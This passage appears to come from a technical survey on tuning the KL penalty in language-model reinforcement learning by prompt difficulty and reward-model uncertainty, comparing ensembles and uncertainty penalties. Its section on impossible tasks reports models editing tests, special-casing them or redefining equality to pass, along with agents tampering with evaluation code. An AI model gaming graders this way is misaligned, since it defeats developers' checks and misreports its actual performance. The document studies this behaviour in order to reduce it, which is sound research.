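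Lin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and measured how many problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts. Changing β alone raised the average over six benchmarks from 74.0% to 75.2%. The whole gain came from AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, of which the model solved 22 instead of 19. Scores fell on three benchmarks and stayed the same on the other two.

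EXPO also samples prompts more often when their pass rate is near 50%. This sampling alone gained 2.3 points, and adapting β as well added only 0.4. This suggests that choosing prompts is a better first use of difficulty than adapting β.

### How developers set the penalty by domain

In published model reports, the KL penalty tends to vary by domain, if at all, and not by pass rate. The clearest example is *DeepSeek-V3.2*, from December 2025, which favors a weak penalty or none in mathematics. The graders also differed by domain. According to Raschka's *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2*, rules scored reasoning and agent tasks, while a language model scored general requests using a separate rubric for each prompt.

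The standard explanation for this pattern, given in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), is that the penalty keeps the model near the responses on which the reward model is reliable. When answers can be checked, there is no learned reward model, so this reason for the penalty no longer applies. On this account, mathematics gets a loose limit because it is easy to grade, regardless of how difficult the problems are.

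But a prompt's domain only roughly indicates how the answer is graded. Raschka notes that V3.2's mathematics training also used the reward method of DeepSeekMath-V2, in which a learned verifier scores written proofs. DeepSeek had to train another model to detect when the verifier reported flaws that didn't exist. A single weak penalty for all of mathematics would apply to these proofs as well as to problems with a numerical answer.

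Other developers have dropped the penalty. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert lists GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and K3. Lambert's own group tested a small penalty while training an agent to use a computer terminal. It made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the group left it out of the final version. The Olmo 3 developers, quoted by Raschka, wrote that removing the penalty "does not lead to over-optimization or destabilized training". Lambert agrees that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. These reports cover whole training runs, though, and the average can look good even when the model exploits the grader on a minority of prompts.

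*GLM-5* (2026) describes other ways to handle difficult prompts and unreliable graders. For reasoning, Z.ai chose mathematics and science problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but stronger models could. This excludes some broken problems, because at least one model has given an answer that the grader accepts. For general requests, Z.ai combined rules, reward models and language-model judges. It found that reward models were easier to exploit and judges were more variable.

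A penalty can also be used to prevent forgetting, a reason that has little to do with either kind of difficulty. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on chat while applying a KL penalty to stored mathematics prompts but not to the chat prompts. In one experiment, training without the penalty gave average scores of 4.1 in mathematics and 74.0 in chat. The best version of the penalty, which covered only correct responses, gave 36.8 and 69.3. This method limits how far the model moves on prompts where it could lose an ability, but not on the prompts it is learning from. GLM-5's last training stage had a similar purpose. It pulled the model towards the final version from each earlier stage, on prompts from that stage's training set.

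### Exploitation when a task is impossible

The case for a tighter limit on harder prompts is that cheating may be the easiest way to pass when a model can't find an honest solution. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, tested the extreme case by altering the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification and telling models to follow the specification. An honest solution then fails, so a pass shows that the model exploited the tests. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that recognized a particular test, or redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded.

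GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of bugs in real software projects, after the tasks were altered to make honest success impossible. On LiveCodeBench, a set of short algorithmic problems, it cheated on 2.9% after the same kind of alteration. The honest pass rate was zero on both, so it cannot explain the difference. The SWE-bench tasks involved many files and gave the agent tools, while the LiveCodeBench tasks used a simple setup without tools. The opportunities for cheating probably mattered more than how hard the tasks were to solve honestly.

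Zhong and colleagues then changed the conditions on a version of the tasks whose tests contradicted each other:

| Change | Benchmark | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
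| Several submissions, with feedback on failures | SWE-bench | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

The last row is the closest to evidence that difficulty itself has an effect, since models that keep failing may become more inclined to cheat. But the increase is small, and additional submissions also give a model more chances. The other rows show how much cheating can vary when the task is equally impossible. The option to stop helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero for the models tested, but also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks.

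The Qwen Team recorded suspicious behavior on ordinary training tasks, where honest success was possible. Its model passed 60% of the time overall, compared with 41% for attempts that tampered with the evaluation code and 72% for attempts that retrieved an existing solution. The low figure for tampering might mean that the agent tampers when it is stuck on a hard task, or that tampering rarely works, and the data can't distinguish between the two.

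The team then filtered out poor tasks and monitored the agent's actions for cheating. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks the agent solved by exploiting the grader fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share it solved legitimately rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. A tighter KL limit probably wouldn't achieve both, because it restrains honest improvement as well as cheating.

### When the two arguments conflict

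In a simple model, loosening the limit on a prompt produces more accepted answers but doesn't change the share of them that is wrong. Suppose the reference model gives a correct answer with probability a and a wrong answer that the grader accepts with probability b. The grader gives 1 to both and 0 to everything else. The exponential solution then multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the share of accepted answers that is wrong is b/(a + b) for every β.

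Now count a correct answer as worth 1, a rejected answer as 0, and an accepted wrong answer as −c. If the optimized model's responses pass with probability q, their average value is

q · (a − c·b)/(a + b).

More pressure raises q. It therefore helps when a is greater than c·b and does harm when a is smaller. For example, let b be 0.5% and c be 2, so that an accepted wrong answer does twice as much harm as a correct one does good:

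| Chance of a correct answer before training | Wrong share of accepted answers | Average value once every answer passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.97 |
| 5% | 9% | 0.73 |
| 0.5% | 50% | −0.50 |
| 0.05% | 91% | −1.73 |

The grader has the same error rate in every row, yet optimization is beneficial in the first two and harmful in the last two. It becomes harmful once the chance of a correct answer falls below 1%. With a perfect grader, b is zero and no prompt is too hard to optimize, so the two arguments conflict only when the grader makes mistakes. The effect of optimization then depends on how often the grader errs compared with how often the model answers correctly, so a grader that is good enough for easy prompts may be too poor for hard ones.

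The formula also suggests that adjusting β is often the wrong response to a flawed pass/fail grader. The average value either rises steadily or falls steadily as q increases, so a moderate limit is never the best choice for that prompt by itself. If a is greater than c·b, the developer should optimize freely, and if it is smaller, the developer should leave the prompt out or repair the grader. A moderate limit makes more sense with a reward model whose scores vary, as in the three-response example, where some pressure improved quality but more reduced it.

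Real training can be worse than this. A model learns from a small number of samples, and if the first accepted response to a hard prompt is an exploit, training reinforces it before any honest solution appears. Because the same network handles every prompt, the exploit may also spread to prompts that the model could have solved honestly.

A rule that loosens β whenever the pass rate is low is therefore risky with an unreliable grader. Hong and colleagues' rule cuts the penalty by 71% on a response that is the only one of eight to pass. That response is a valuable discovery if the grader is nearly perfect, but it may well be an exploit if the task's tests reject correct solutions. Their problems had answers that a program could compare, so the program probably accepted few wrong solutions, though it would also accept lucky guesses.

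The experiments on difficulty and β don't test this directly. Hong and colleagues and Lin and colleagues report accuracy on benchmarks with checkable answers but don't count how often the model exploits the grader. Zhong and colleagues count exploits but compare finished models, without varying the optimization pressure that produced them. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) does vary β with a weak grader, rewarding models for confidence in their own code instead of for passing tests. A β of 0.005 only moderately reduced collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. That is some evidence that a penalty helps when the reward is poor, but the study doesn't show whether the right strength depends on the prompt's difficulty.

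A low pass rate is a reason for a looser limit on optimization pressure only if the developer also has evidence that the grader is right about the few responses it accepts. For a formal proof, the checker provides most of that evidence, as long as the formal statement matches what its author meant. The developer needs a separate estimate of the grader's reliability when the response is a prose proof or an essay.

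## How much reward-model uncertainty should tighten the limit

A developer who can estimate the reward model's reliability can raise the penalty coefficient β on prompts where the reward model is unreliable, which limits how far the policy moves from its reference there. The developer can also subtract a penalty from individual responses whose quality is uncertain, which changes the direction in which the policy moves. The right size for either adjustment depends on how much of the uncertainty the scores already reflect.

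### Distance and direction

Under the exponential solution, the response with the highest proxy score has its probability multiplied by the largest factor, whatever β is. In the three-response example at the beginning, C scored 0.64 and A scored 0.62, although A was much better. Every β therefore raises the odds of C relative to A, and the best β gave a mean true quality of about 0.86.

Suppose the developer knows that C's score is doubtful and subtracts 0.03 from it. A now has the highest score, so a looser limit helps. At β = 0.005, the subtraction lowers C's share from 69% to 0.5% and raises mean true quality from 0.56 to 0.90. No β could have achieved this with the original scores.

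Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the same distinction, saying that the KL penalty controls "how far" the policy moves and their method controls "which directions". Their method considers how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to move a response's score from one side of its group's average to the other. If a small change would be enough, the response gets little or even negative weight in the update. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, instead penalize responses whose internal representations in the reward model are outliers compared with those of the reference model's responses.

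### A penalty shared by every response cancels

Subtracting the same amount, u(x), from the score of every response to a prompt does not make training more cautious on prompts where the reward model is unreliable. The subtraction multiplies every response's weight in the exponential solution by the same factor, exp(−u(x)/β), which cancels when the weights are divided by the normalizing constant Z(x). GRPO removes the penalty when it subtracts the group's mean reward, and best-of-N picks the same response with or without it. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) restates the result for training that rewards a policy's entropy instead of penalizing its divergence from a reference.

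Only uncertainty about the differences between responses matters. This complicates the use of ensembles, because preference data determine a reward model's scores only up to a constant for each prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the minimum or median over an ensemble is meaningless if its members use different constants. If one of five models scores every response to a prompt 10 points lower than the others, the minimum is always that model's score and the other four have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues added a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair towards zero. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a similar term so that the variance across its ensemble reflects uncertainty rather than arbitrary offsets.

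To make a prompt's overall unreliability count, the developer has to change β or, equivalently, shrink the gaps between the scores.

### The best β for a noisy reward

Suppose that, across the reference model's responses to a prompt, true reward is normally distributed with variance s², and the proxy adds independent, normally distributed noise with variance σ². Let β be the coefficient the developer would choose if the proxy were perfect. The developer might use β to account for a real harm from moving away from the reference, such as forgetting, or to divide a limited average divergence among prompts.

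The developer wants to maximize average true reward minus β·KL, but sees only the proxy score r. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that an expected-reward objective depends on an uncertain reward only through its mean. The developer should therefore replace each score with the expected true reward given that score. With independent normal noise, this is

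r · s²/(s² + σ²),

plus a constant that cancels. It is the shrinkage factor that Gao and colleagues used. Putting it into the exponential solution has the same effect as keeping the raw scores and using the coefficient

β · (1 + σ²/s²).

Using a coefficient b with the raw scores moves the policy (s² + σ²)/(2b²) nats and raises true reward by s²/b. The noise increases the distance but adds nothing to the true gain. For β = 1 and s² = 1:

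| Noise variance σ² | Coefficient used | KL (nats) | True gain | True gain minus KL cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 (best) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 5 (best) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Ignoring a little noise in the reward model barely reduces the net benefit. But when the noise variance is four times the true variance, ignoring it turns a small net benefit into a large net loss.

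The adjustment depends on the ratio of the noise variance to the variance in true quality, so noise alone does not determine how much to tighten the limit. If the noise variance is 4 and the variance in true quality is 16, the best coefficient is only 1.25β. A medical question whose possible answers range from excellent to dangerous could therefore need less tightening than a request for a slogan, even if the reward model makes larger errors on the medical question.

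GRPO incidentally makes part of this adjustment by dividing by the standard deviation. On the noisiest prompt in the table, the proxy's standard deviation is √5, so the division raises the effective coefficient from 1 to about 2.2. The net result is −0.05, much better than the −1.5 without it but still below the best result of 0.1. The division also mistakenly tightens the limit when the reward is reliable and a large spread reflects only real differences between responses.

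### Estimating the adjustment

The spread of proxy scores reveals only the sum of s² and σ², so the developer needs some other evidence to separate them. One source is how often the reward model ranks two responses correctly. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same normal model to relate a reward model's accuracy to its noise. If a is the accuracy on random pairs of responses to the same prompt, the model implies

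1 + σ²/s² = 1/sin²(π(a − ½)),

where π is the number and not the policy.

| Accuracy on random pairs | Multiply β by |
|---|---|
| 60% | 10.5 |
| 65% | 4.9 |
| 70% | 2.9 |
| 75% | 2.0 |
| 80% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 1.1 |

Raising agreement with human labels from 60% to 70% lowers the multiplier much more than raising it from 80% to 90%. Eisenstein and colleagues' 220-million-parameter reward models for summaries agreed with human labels on 65.8% of pairs, and their 3-billion-parameter models agreed on 71.4%. These rates would correspond to multipliers of 4.4 and 2.6. Both multipliers are probably too high, because some of the disagreement comes from errors in the human labels.

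A more direct method is to collect trustworthy judgments of several responses to each prompt and regress them on the proxy scores within each prompt. The slope estimates s²/(s² + σ²), and the best coefficient is β divided by the slope. After their experiments, Gao and colleagues did something similar for whole reward models by rescaling each proxy's scores so that its predicted preference probabilities fitted a validation set. To vary β by input, a developer would need a separate slope for each kind of prompt, since a single prompt rarely has enough trustworthy judgments.

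Some evidence suggests that less reliable reward models need a tighter limit. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that overall performance fell sharply as β shrank with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, while a 70-billion-parameter reward model did better at a smaller β. This compares reward models rather than prompts, but the results also differed by task. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 were highest at the lowest β tested, while scores in grade-school mathematics fell. The reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences, and GPT-4 also judged AlpacaEval 2, so the proxy was probably closer to the measure of success on that benchmark.

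### Pessimism about individual responses

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a probability distribution p over the possible rewards of each response, which could come from an ensemble. They look for a single effective reward to put in its place. To be cautious, they consider alternative distributions Q that are worse than p, and charge β for every nat by which Q diverges from p. The effective reward is the lowest value of

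E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p).

This is the penalized objective from the beginning with the sign of the reward reversed, so the solution has the same form. The worst Q is proportional to p(r)·exp(−r/β), and substituting it gives

effective reward = −β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

If p is normal with mean μ and variance τ², this equals

μ − τ²/(2β).

Three common ways of combining an ensemble follow from the general formula. As β grows, the increasing penalty for departing from p moves the effective reward toward the ensemble's mean. As β approaches zero, the effective reward approaches the lowest score in the ensemble. For a normal distribution, the effective reward is the mean minus a multiple of the variance, and developers usually tune that multiple by trial and error.

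Suppose five reward models, after centering, give one response scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2. The mean is 2 and the sample variance is 5.

| β | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.78 | 1.75 |
| 1 | −0.42 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | −1.20 | −3 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −23 |
| Approaching 0 | −2 | No lower limit |

Suppose all five models score a second response 1.5. The disputed response has the higher mean score, but the second has the higher minimum. The exact formula switches between them at β ≈ 4.8, and the variance rule switches at β = 5.

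At small β, the variance rule scores the disputed response far below the lowest score any of the five models gave it. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge this but still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because five scores are too few to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

This is a practical problem if the developer uses the same β for pessimism as for the KL penalty. In the final settings of Ono and colleagues' main experiments, the KL coefficient ranged from 0.005 to 0.1, so the multiple of the variance, 1/(2β), would be between 5 and 100. The exact formula would give almost the same result as taking the lowest score, since with five models it can exceed that score by at most β·log 5, or 0.016 at β = 0.01. Hahami and colleagues note that the two coefficients have different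 purposes and "need not coincide". But a developer who separates them has to choose a second coefficient, and avoiding that choice was one attraction of the formula.

The formula also takes the worst case for each response separately, so two responses' low scores may come from different reward models even if no single model gives both. Ono and colleagues consider using a single worst-case reward model for all responses, but they find that this does not distinguish responses with reliable scores from those with unreliable ones. They prefer separate worst cases, while acknowledging that these are more conservative.

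Uncertainty does not have to count against a response. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic formula by treating exp(r/β) as the likelihood that a response is optimal and averaging it over the possible rewards. For a normal distribution, this gives μ + τ²/(2β), where the second term is a bonus for uncertainty. A developer who only wants the highest expected reward should use μ without adjustment. Pessimism therefore needs a further reason, such as caring more about bad outcomes than good ones, or doubting that p itself is accurate.

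### Counting the same uncertainty twice

The rule for β corrects a raw score, while the pessimistic formula starts from an expected reward and adds caution. In the normal model, once the developer has shrunk the score, the uncertainty that remains about a response's true reward has variance

τ² = s²σ²/(s² + σ²).

With s² = 1 and σ² = 4, this is 0.8 for every response to the prompt. Pessimism at β = 1 subtracts 0.4 from each of them, so the penalty cancels. If the noise is equally large for every response, raising β helps but pessimism has no effect.

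Pessimism matters when some responses to a prompt have noisier scores than others, although shrinkage changes the direction in that case too. Suppose s² = 1, the average true reward is zero and β = 1, and compare two responses:

| | Noisy response | Reliable response | Advantage of the reliable one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Noise variance | 4 | 0.25 | |
| Expected true reward | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
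| Expected reward minus τ²/(2β) | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Taking expectations is enough to reverse the ranking. Pessimism then widens the gap a little.

Suppose the developer skips the expectation and subtracts half the noise variance from the raw scores, which leaves 1 and 1.875, and also raises β for the prompt to 3.125 based on its average noise of 2.125. Training then multiplies the odds in favor of the reliable response by only exp(0.875/3.125), or about 1.3. Shrinkage alone would have multiplied them by 2.7, and shrinkage with pessimism by 3.7. The noise lowers the scores, and the higher β then weakens the effect of every difference between them, including the differences that the developer can trust.

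Whether an ensemble's average is a raw score or an expected reward depends on how the ensemble was built. If its members are plausible samples given the preference data, their average may already be close to zero where the data provide little information. If they share the same noise, averaging does not remove it. The regression described above can distinguish these cases. A slope near 1 means the scores are already expected rewards and β should not change. A slope of 0.2 means the developer should multiply β by 5 or the scores by 0.2, but not both.

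The case for varying β by reliability depends on the reward scores being badly scaled. If they already equal the expected true reward on every prompt, a single β is best.

### What the normal model leaves out

In this model, the true gain, s²/b, keeps rising as b falls, however noisy the proxy is. The loss of 1.5 in the first table comes entirely from the cost of 2.5 nats of divergence, most of which came from optimizing for noise in the proxy. The model therefore describes wasted divergence rather than overoptimization. It also cannot explain why a limit is necessary, because if divergence had no cost, β would be zero, and so would β·(1 + σ²/s²).

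Allowing the errors to depend on true quality can make optimization harmful. If the covariance between true reward and error is c, the slope becomes

(s² + c)/(s² + σ² + 2c).

With s² = 1, σ² = 4 and c = −1.5, the slope is −0.25. The reward model overrates bad responses so much that any optimization lowers true quality, so the developer should leave the prompt out. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that this cannot happen with normal distributions if true reward varies more than the error does.

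Even then, true reward either always rises or always falls with pressure. For it to rise and then fall, as Gao and colleagues observed, the responses with the highest proxy scores have to be worse than those with slightly lower scores. The best reward to optimize is then the expected true quality at each proxy score, which multiplying β by a constant can only approximate. Kwa and colleagues showed that a KL limit may give no protection when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed.

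The noise may also grow during training. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models of each size that differed only in their random seeds and had almost the same accuracy on ordinary data. The models agreed less about the responses of a policy after reinforcement learning, especially when the KL penalty was weak. A multiplier estimated from the reference model's responses may therefore be too small later on. Wang, Liu and Blanchet give a bound with the same implication. For any λ > 0, the reward model's average absolute error on a prompt is at most

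(KL + log E_ref[exp(λ·error)])/λ,

where the expectation is over the reference model's responses. This is only an upper limit on the error, but they use it to justify an uncertainty allowance for each prompt that increases with how far the policy has moved on that prompt.

### Whether a smaller step can make up for a wrong reward

Wang, Liu and Blanchet object to relying on KL limits at all. They argue that if the proxy is wrong, maximizing it within a smaller region is still maximizing the wrong thing. They call a KL limit "a last-resort hedge" that only restricts the damage, and they would rather correct the reward itself.

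Their correction is based on regret, the gap between a policy's reward and that of the best policy under the same plausible reward function. They choose the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. Ordinary worst-case pessimism, in their setting, penalizes a policy in proportion to the highest probability it gives to any response. This favors spreading probability over many responses, regardless of which the proxy ranks highest. The regret criterion uses the ranking, and they prove that it gives at least as much true reward when the ranking is correct. In their experiments it also did better than plain GRPO, while ordinary worst-case pessimism did worse.

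The objection holds for the three-response example, where no β could stop the policy from favoring C over A. It is weaker when the errors are independent noise of equal size. The expected true reward then ranks the responses in the same order as the proxy, so the available information offers no better direction for optimization. The proxy exaggerates the gaps between responses, and a larger β corrects for this.

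A limit can also help when the developer knows roughly how wrong the reward is, but not in which direction. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats reward functions as vectors and assumes a known maximum angle between the proxy and the true reward. It uses this angle to derive a stopping point before true reward can begin to fall. If the true reward is close to the proxy, stopping there gives up further gains in true reward.

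Correcting the reward has not made limits unnecessary either. Ono and colleagues' method did better than ordinary training at KL coefficients of 0.005 and 0.01, but at 0.001 it failed to prevent a collapse in quality. Wang, Liu and Blanchet use no KL penalty, yet they report that all the methods they tested, including their own, can deteriorate once the policy moves too far from its starting point.

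## What happened when uncertainty penalties were tested

In most published tests, the uncertainty penalty changes the scores or weights of individual responses. This reduced overoptimization in several tests, but hardly any examined whether some prompts need a tighter limit on optimization pressure than others.

### The first ensemble experiments

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used Gao and colleagues' design, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human judges. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and the policy had 1.4 billion. Each ensemble consisted of five smaller reward models trained on the same preferences from different random seeds. A response's score was either the lowest score in the ensemble or the mean score minus a multiple of the variance. The researchers also ran versions in which a quarter of the preference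 labels were wrong.

In best-of-N, with N as high as 12,500, both conservative scores almost eliminated overoptimization and improved performance by up to 70% over a single reward model. With PPO, they always reduced overoptimization but did not always prevent it. Combining them with a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance.

This design favors ensembles. The gold model both labeled the training pairs and scored the results, and the wrong labels were random, so the proxies' errors came largely from chance and limited capacity. Human labels can also contain systematic errors, such as a bias toward long answers, and every model trained on them may learn the same bias.

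Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on dialogue, summarization and factual consistency. They trained 25 reward models of each size, one for each combination of five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds, and compared ensembles of five with single models at several strengths of KL penalty. Ensembles did better than single models, especially when their members had different pretraining seeds. But optimization still exploited errors that all the members shared. Dialogue models formatted too many answers as lists. Summaries of Reddit posts became longer and copied more of the original, while models rewarded for factual consistency wrote short summaries with few specifics. A penalty on disagreement does little to prevent exploitation of shared errors, because the members' scores agree.

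### Why one ensemble won 6% of comparisons and a newer method 60%

Ono and colleagues reported a much worse result for ensembles. They trained models from two open families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, to summarize Reddit posts and to follow instructions, and a stronger model compared each output with a reference answer from the dataset. Their own method, SignCert-PO, is the one described earlier, which reduces or reverses the update for a response whose score could easily cross its group's average. The ensemble method subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation among three reward models. These are the shares of comparisons won at the end of training:

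| Task and model | Before RL | No uncertainty adjustment | Ensemble penalty | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
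| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

The gap between 6% and 60% comes from the first row, where the reward model was weak. It had 1 billion parameters and was trained on 116,000 preference pairs, one per prompt. During policy training without an uncertainty adjustment, it agreed with the gold model on only 53% of pairs on average. With about five times as many preference pairs, policies trained without an adjustment won 63% of comparisons, and the best version of SignCert-PO won 68%.

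The size of the benefit also depends on when the win rate is measured. Without an adjustment, the win rate reached 55.8% during training and then fell to 21.0%. With SignCert-PO, it peaked at 62.1%. A developer who could stop each run at its best point would see a difference of about 6 percentage points instead of 39. Ono and colleagues do not report the ensemble's peak. Optimization was also strong. Without an adjustment, gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of around 100 nats for summaries of at most 53 tokens.

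The small size of the reward models does not explain the ensemble's failure, because three models with 1 billion parameters each did no better (5.9%) than the original ones with 410 million. The penalty may have been too weak or too strong. Ono and colleagues list the settings they searched for the other reinforcement-learning methods, but give no range for the ensemble's penalty. The reward models may also have shared the same errors. In one published example, the model trained with the ensemble repeats the word "help", and the gold model scores this summary far below the one from a model trained without an adjustment. If all three reward models overrated pleas for help, the penalty would not have discouraged such summaries.

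Both instruction-following tests used prompts from AlpacaFarm, as Coste and colleagues had. The ensemble did better than no adjustment on both tests. Its win rates were about the same as before reinforcement learning, so it prevented damage but did not improve the model much.

The evidence that SignCert-PO beats a single β is stronger than the evidence that it beats ensembles. For the two smaller models, Ono and colleagues tried six values of β from 0 to 0.2 and chose the best according to the gold model. However, they tried nothing between 0.01 and 0.1, and 0.01 was the best for Pythia 1B, so a value in that gap might have stopped the policy closer to its peak. They did not search over β for the larger models.

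SignCert-PO also needed tuning. Its main setting is the share of responses in each batch whose updates it reverses. On Pythia 1B, reversing 10% gave a win rate of 20%, about the same as with no adjustment, while reversing 40% gave the 60% in the table. On Qwen 1.5B, reversing a larger share only lowered the win rate. Ono and colleagues chose the share using the gold model's verdicts on the evaluation prompts. A developer would have to replace those verdicts with other trustworthy judgments.

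On Pythia 1B, a simpler version of the method achieved about 85% of the full method's improvement over no adjustment, without estimating which responses the reward model was unsure about. It used only the distance between a response's score and its group's average. It moves every score towards the average by the same amount, which reverses the update for scores that were already close. This version won 54.3% of comparisons, and using the reward model's internal features added the remaining 6 points.

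### Similar average reward with fewer bad runs

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) measured the chance that training makes a model worse. Their method multiplies each response's KL term by the variance of that response's estimated reward, so increasing the probability of a response with an uncertain score incurs a larger penalty.

They trained GPT-2 with an ensemble of ten reward models and judged the results with a larger reward model. They also trained Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B with rewards from language models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave a range of plausible scores for each text's aesthetic quality. For each combination, they trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with the variance-weighted version.

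| Model and scorer | Mean reward, ordinary | Mean reward, weighted | Worse than reference, ordinary | Worse than reference, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ensemble | 0.31 | 0.34 | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.09 | 33.06 | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-V3 | 45.97 | 45.98 | 18% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.12 | 32.13 | 39% | 16% |

The differences in mean reward were not statistically significant, but the weighted runs varied less, so fewer of them ended below the reference. This matters to a developer who can do only one run. The result is weaker evidence about overoptimization, because the experiment did not measure how true quality changed as optimization pressure increased.

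The GPT-2 result is the most informative. In the other experiments, Banerjee and colleagues drew each training reward at random from the scorer's range and treated the midpoint as the true reward. This made the errors random and gave the method their exact variance. The published learning rate for Qwen is also only about three billionths. If that figure is correct, training can hardly have changed the model.

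Banerjee and colleagues adjusted the penalty so that the two methods reached similar KL divergences, which makes it less likely that the weighted policies were safer only because they moved less. They did not search for the best uniform β.

They state that the best policy under their objective multiplies each response's reference probability by exp[r/(βσ²)], where r is the response's score and σ² is its variance. This is correct only if all responses to a prompt have the same variance. Otherwise, the exact solution favors lower-variance responses even when all scores are equal. For example, if two responses have equal scores and equal reference probabilities but variances of 1 and 4, the lower-variance response gets 74% of the probability for any β. The method therefore changes which responses the policy favors as well as how far the policy moves from the reference.

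### Two tests with no language-model training

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) bases the case for its method on how well its reward model predicts human ratings. The model estimates several quantiles of the rating a response would receive, and uses them to give an interval as well as a score. The researchers set the interval's width by conformal prediction, in which they hold back some rated responses and widen the interval until it contains, for example, 90% of those responses' ratings. GRPO would then give less weight to responses with wide intervals.

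On three datasets, they took the half of the test responses that each method was most certain about and measured how well the method predicted the ratings. Their model explained 54%, 79% and 99% of the variance in ratings, compared with 53%, 77% and 96% for the best alternative. The abstract also reports less reward hacking and better alignment than standard GRPO, but the published results include no policy training, and the limitations section leaves most evaluation of policy training to future work.

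Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trained policies in grid worlds and on simulated robots. In the grid worlds, trap squares gave a misleading reward of 4, while the real goal was worth 10. The method divides an action's estimated value by a number that grows with disagreement among five value estimates and among three simulated annotators. In the smallest grid, trap visits fell from 16 to about zero.

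One of the annotators gave highly variable rewards specifically on the trap squares, so disagreement marked the errors that the agent was supposed to avoid. This doesn't explain the whole effect, since using only the disagreement among value estimates still reduced trap visits to 4. In the largest grid, trap visits fell by 94% compared with a standard algorithm, but the agent's average reward was only 1.2, so it may often have avoided the traps without reaching the goal. Singha also reports 10 visits for the same method in that grid in one table and 274 in another.

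Dividing by uncertainty favors uncertain actions instead of penalizing them when estimated values are negative. An action worth −4 with a divisor of 2 scores −2, which beats a reliable action worth −3. The tests included no comparison with a tuned uniform β, and the grid-world agents had no reference model to stay close to.

### How uncertainty estimates fail under optimization

Disagreement within an ensemble measures only the errors that differ between its members. Suppose each reward model's score contains a shared error with variance 4 and a separate error with variance 1. The error in the mean of five members then has variance 4.2, with 4 from the shared error and 0.2 from the separate errors. The variance among the members will be about 1, so an estimate based on their disagreement would include only the 0.2. Adding more members reduces the separate part but leaves the shared part at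 4.

Penalizing disagreement among reward models can shift optimization toward errors the models share. For example, if two responses are equally good, one of five reward models might overrate the first by 6, while all five overrate the second by 1. The ensemble's mean then overrates the first by 1.2 and the second by 1, so optimization without a penalty favors the first. Subtracting a tenth of the variance reduces the first response's excess score to 0.48 and leaves the second's at 1. The policy switches to the second response, and the mean's overrating of the chosen response falls only from 1.2 to 1.

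Small ensembles also miss errors by chance. The typical error of about 71% in a five-member variance estimate becomes 100% with three members, as in Ono and colleagues' comparison. If the members' scores are normally distributed, a policy can find many uncertain responses on which they happen to agree:

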